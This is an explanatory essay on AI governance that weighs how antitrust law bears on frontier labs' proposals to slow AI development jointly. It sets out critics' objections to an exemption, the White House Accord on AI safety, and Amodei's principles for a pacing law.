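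In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) mainly argues that legal uncertainty can prevent cooperation that courts would have allowed. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for the first time, but only models already public. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may explain this, though the companies had other reasons to keep unreleased models from a competitor. An investigation can be expensive even for a company that has done nothing wrong. Clubic notes that an investigation into a joint slowdown could last years and require the labs to produce millions of pages of documents.

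OpenAI's charter shows how a safety promise can become an antitrust problem. It commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it would need the other lab's consent to assist it, so a court might find that the two competitors had agreed to produce less. Felstead adds that the promise is so vague that OpenAI may never have to keep it.

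He proposes a narrow safe harbour, a set of conditions under which labs could cooperate without breaking the law. Congress could amend the research act to allow restrictions on output that demonstrably reduce a particular risk. For instance, if one lab found that its model could help make a biological weapon, the labs could pause similar work for a limited time, in public and subject to review. Congress could also extend the cybersecurity exemption to AI. Without Congress, the Justice Department and the FTC could reissue the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they withdrew in December 2024. Alternatively, the Justice Department could review a specific plan in advance.

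Current and former officials replied to Amodei that existing law was enough, in statements collected in a legal analysis on Mondaq. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said on 19 September that AI companies "do not need to coordinate" to make safe products, and that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate safety work. Stanley Woodward, who now runs the division, pointed to the 2014 cybersecurity statement and said that any frontier lab with a concern "would get a meeting". Bloomberg reported that the department was considering new guidance.

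The officials make a strong case about sharing safety information, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already begun to do, but a less convincing one about a joint slowdown. According to the analysis on Mondaq, the 2014 statement does not necessarily settle whether labs may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. Kanter's premise is also disputed, because in Gan's model a lab that slows down alone achieves only about a quarter of what a limit on all three labs would.

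An agency could promise in new guidance not to sue, but it couldn't stop customers or state attorneys general from suing. A customer who wins a private antitrust case usually collects three times the damage, so if a delay had cost customers $2 billion, the labs could owe $6 billion. Felstead's amendment would give the labs more protection than Woodward's meeting, because judges have to follow a statute.

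### Opponents with different reasons

Critics of corporate power opposed the waiver, including Karpf (2026) in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* and Hanley and Rao (2026) in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Defenders of free markets also opposed it, for example in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel*.

| Opponent | Why they distrust the waiver | What they want instead |
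|---|---|---|
| Lina Khan, a former FTC chair | Existing law already covers "dangerous, unvetted or defective products" | Enforcement of that law against AI companies |
| Dave Karpf, a critic of technology executives | The AI industry can't restrain itself, even if some of its leaders mean well | Oversight by a government that can impose heavy penalties |
| Hanley and Rao | The request is "a ruse" | Structured safety talks until Washington has better leadership |
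| Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chairman | New regulations and an exemption together would protect existing labs from challengers | He leaves AI policy to President Trump |
| David Sacks, an adviser to Trump | The labs want a cartel, and nothing stops them from slowing down now | Labs that choose not to build superintelligence |
| Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the AI company Cohere | A few large companies would write the rules for everyone | Rules that a wider group writes |
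| The American Conservative | A slowdown would save the leading labs money and keep competitors out | Fewer burdens on new companies and open models |

Khan and Ferguson both oppose a special exemption, but they disagree about what should happen without one. Khan wants the government to use its power over the AI companies more aggressively. Ferguson distrusts the regulations the companies ask for as much as the exemption, and said that the combination "sure sounds like moat-digging". Their shared opposition could block an exemption without producing any other policy.

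The Indian Express reported that Sacks told the labs they could avoid superintelligence simply by agreeing not to create it. This advice is awkward for his own side. Taken literally, it calls for an agreement between competitors to restrict output, which is what the waiver would permit. If he meant that each lab should decide alone, he has to explain why any of them would. Alford thinks the labs asked for an exemption precisely because none wants to hold back while the others advance.

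The American Conservative makes a more serious economic argument, that labs spend enormous sums on training because they fear falling behind, and that a joint slowdown would let them all spend less without that fear. It also compares Amodei's evaluators to the published freight rates that railway cartels once lobbied for to stop members from secretly offering discounts.

Pacing does resemble a price-fixing cartel, because both require each participant to know whether the others are keeping their promises. Fudenberg and Koh recommended outside evaluators for this reason. The practical difference is who sets the limit and whether anyone outside the industry can change it.

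Karpf accepts that embedded evaluators might be a good idea, but he doubts they would work without the state. Amodei had compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that those supervisors matter because the government requires banks to admit them and can punish banks for what they find. He adds that an evaluator who does the same work as Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job there. He thinks the arrangement would resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud the accounting firm failed to stop.

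The waiver would therefore divide the regulator's staff. Those who fear loss of control could reasonably want it, because a joint limit might slow the race. Those who put present harms first would see powerful companies exempted from a law that restrains them while offering job applicants nothing in return.

### The White House Accord

Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, accused Amodei of trying to hold back China through "regulatory monopolies", a larger-scale version of Gomez's complaint.

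On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and Musk's xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control: a lab monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor assesses both, and an independent board committee makes sure any problems are fixed.

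The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the Accord at length. The text names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and says that models should not hack into systems "in unintended ways". Its four layers do not mention discrimination, privacy or jobs. Trump called the commitments "morally binding". NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the Accord contains no penalties and does not say who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply.

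The Accord also sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it to leave the race as fast as before. It does move the labs a little closer to what Amodei wanted, because they promise to meet regularly and establish safety standards. But Trump's signature is not an antitrust waiver. In United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil (1940), another case that Holland & Knight cites, oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme and approved of it. The Supreme Court held that such approval would not have protected them, because Congress had set a procedure for obtaining immunity and they had not followed it. If the six companies used their meetings to agree on release dates, a court could likewise hold that Trump's signature did not protect them.

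### From an agreement to a law

Amodei had already written in September that regulation of all US frontier labs would be the most effective way to set the pace, because it would also bind those unwilling to cooperate. On 30 November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined five principles for such a law. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* gives the details:

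- **Risk assessment:** Labs would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and report serious incidents.
- **Testing and audits:** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
- **Embedded evaluators:** Every frontier lab would have to admit them.
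- **A speed limit on self-improvement:** A lab would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- **Pacing:** An agency would set thresholds of capability, and labs could not train or deploy models beyond them without matching improvements in safety.

If a lab finished a much more capable model on 1 March and the wait was 90 days, its engineers could not use it to develop their next frontier model until 30 May. They could use it for safety research in the meantime, and an agency could extend the wait.

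A law like this avoids the antitrust problem because a lab that waits because a statute requires it has made no agreement with its competitors. The labs could also campaign for the law together, since the Supreme Court has long allowed companies to lobby jointly, including for laws that would hurt their rivals.

The November proposal also addresses several of the objections from September. Karpf had said that Amodei trusted the industry to regulate itself. Amodei now wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution", according to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. Khan had stressed that companies are already liable for dangerous products, and Amodei wanted to keep that liability even for companies that complied with the new law. He also wanted to let states pass stricter rules in most areas. Someone who cares mainly about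 present harms could accept those terms, though the law would deal only with frontier labs and mostly with catastrophic risk.

Some people who fear catastrophe think the proposal is too weak. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, Representative Greg Casar calls for a ban on AI too powerful for humans to control, and says he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to impose one. Amodei still considers a full pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. thezvi supports the principles but asks what would make the audits effective, since a lab could write a risk report that met the legal requirements but revealed little. Amodei proposed no figures for the capability thresholds, which will largely determine how much the law slows anyone down.

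Anthropic meanwhile postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. It needed no waiver because it acted alone. Six weeks is a little less than half the lead that the best closed models have over the best open one, so Anthropic could lose much of its advantage if its competitors do not slow down too.

### What both sides could accept, and what it would cost newcomers

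Sharing safety information is the easiest arrangement to accept. Khan and Kanter can support it without an exemption, and a warning about a weakness in one lab's systems may prevent an accident at another. But sharing won't slow the race, and it can leave newcomers behind. The Frontier Model Forum already runs an information-sharing scheme, and its members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Felstead found very few public details of how it works. A start-up outside the group might repeat a mistake that the members had learned to avoid. The group could publish its warnings, but some would help attackers, so a government agency might have to pass those on to smaller companies confidentially.

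Laws that set the pace of AI development could appeal to both sides of the AI debate, because elected governments would set the limits and labs would remain liable for harm. The free-market critics would still object. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, but start-ups that caught up with the leaders would lose the exemption and face new costs. If audits, evaluators and reports cost each frontier lab $50 million a year, Anthropic would pay less than 0.1 per cent of its revenue at its third-quarter rate, while a challenger with annual revenue of $500 million would pay 10 per cent.

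The waiting period could help followers, since a lab three months behind could catch up while the leader waited. Open-weight developers would face a harder problem, because a company that has published a model's weights cannot monitor how people use it or withdraw it if something goes wrong. A regulator might require both as conditions for allowing a very capable model. Unless the law accounted for this, it could exclude open models above the threshold however carefully their developers had tested them.

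Open membership would partly answer Gomez's objection. Any company willing to follow the safety rules could join the talks, as could researchers and representatives of the public. Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, wanted "broad representation", and Hugging Face has asked to join Anthropic's evaluator programme. But a larger group finds it harder to agree on a limit and to notice when a member breaks it. The original members might also write the first standards around tests they already run. A seat on Hassabis's standards body would let Cohere argue against a test it considered unnecessary, but it would still have to pay for the test if it lost.
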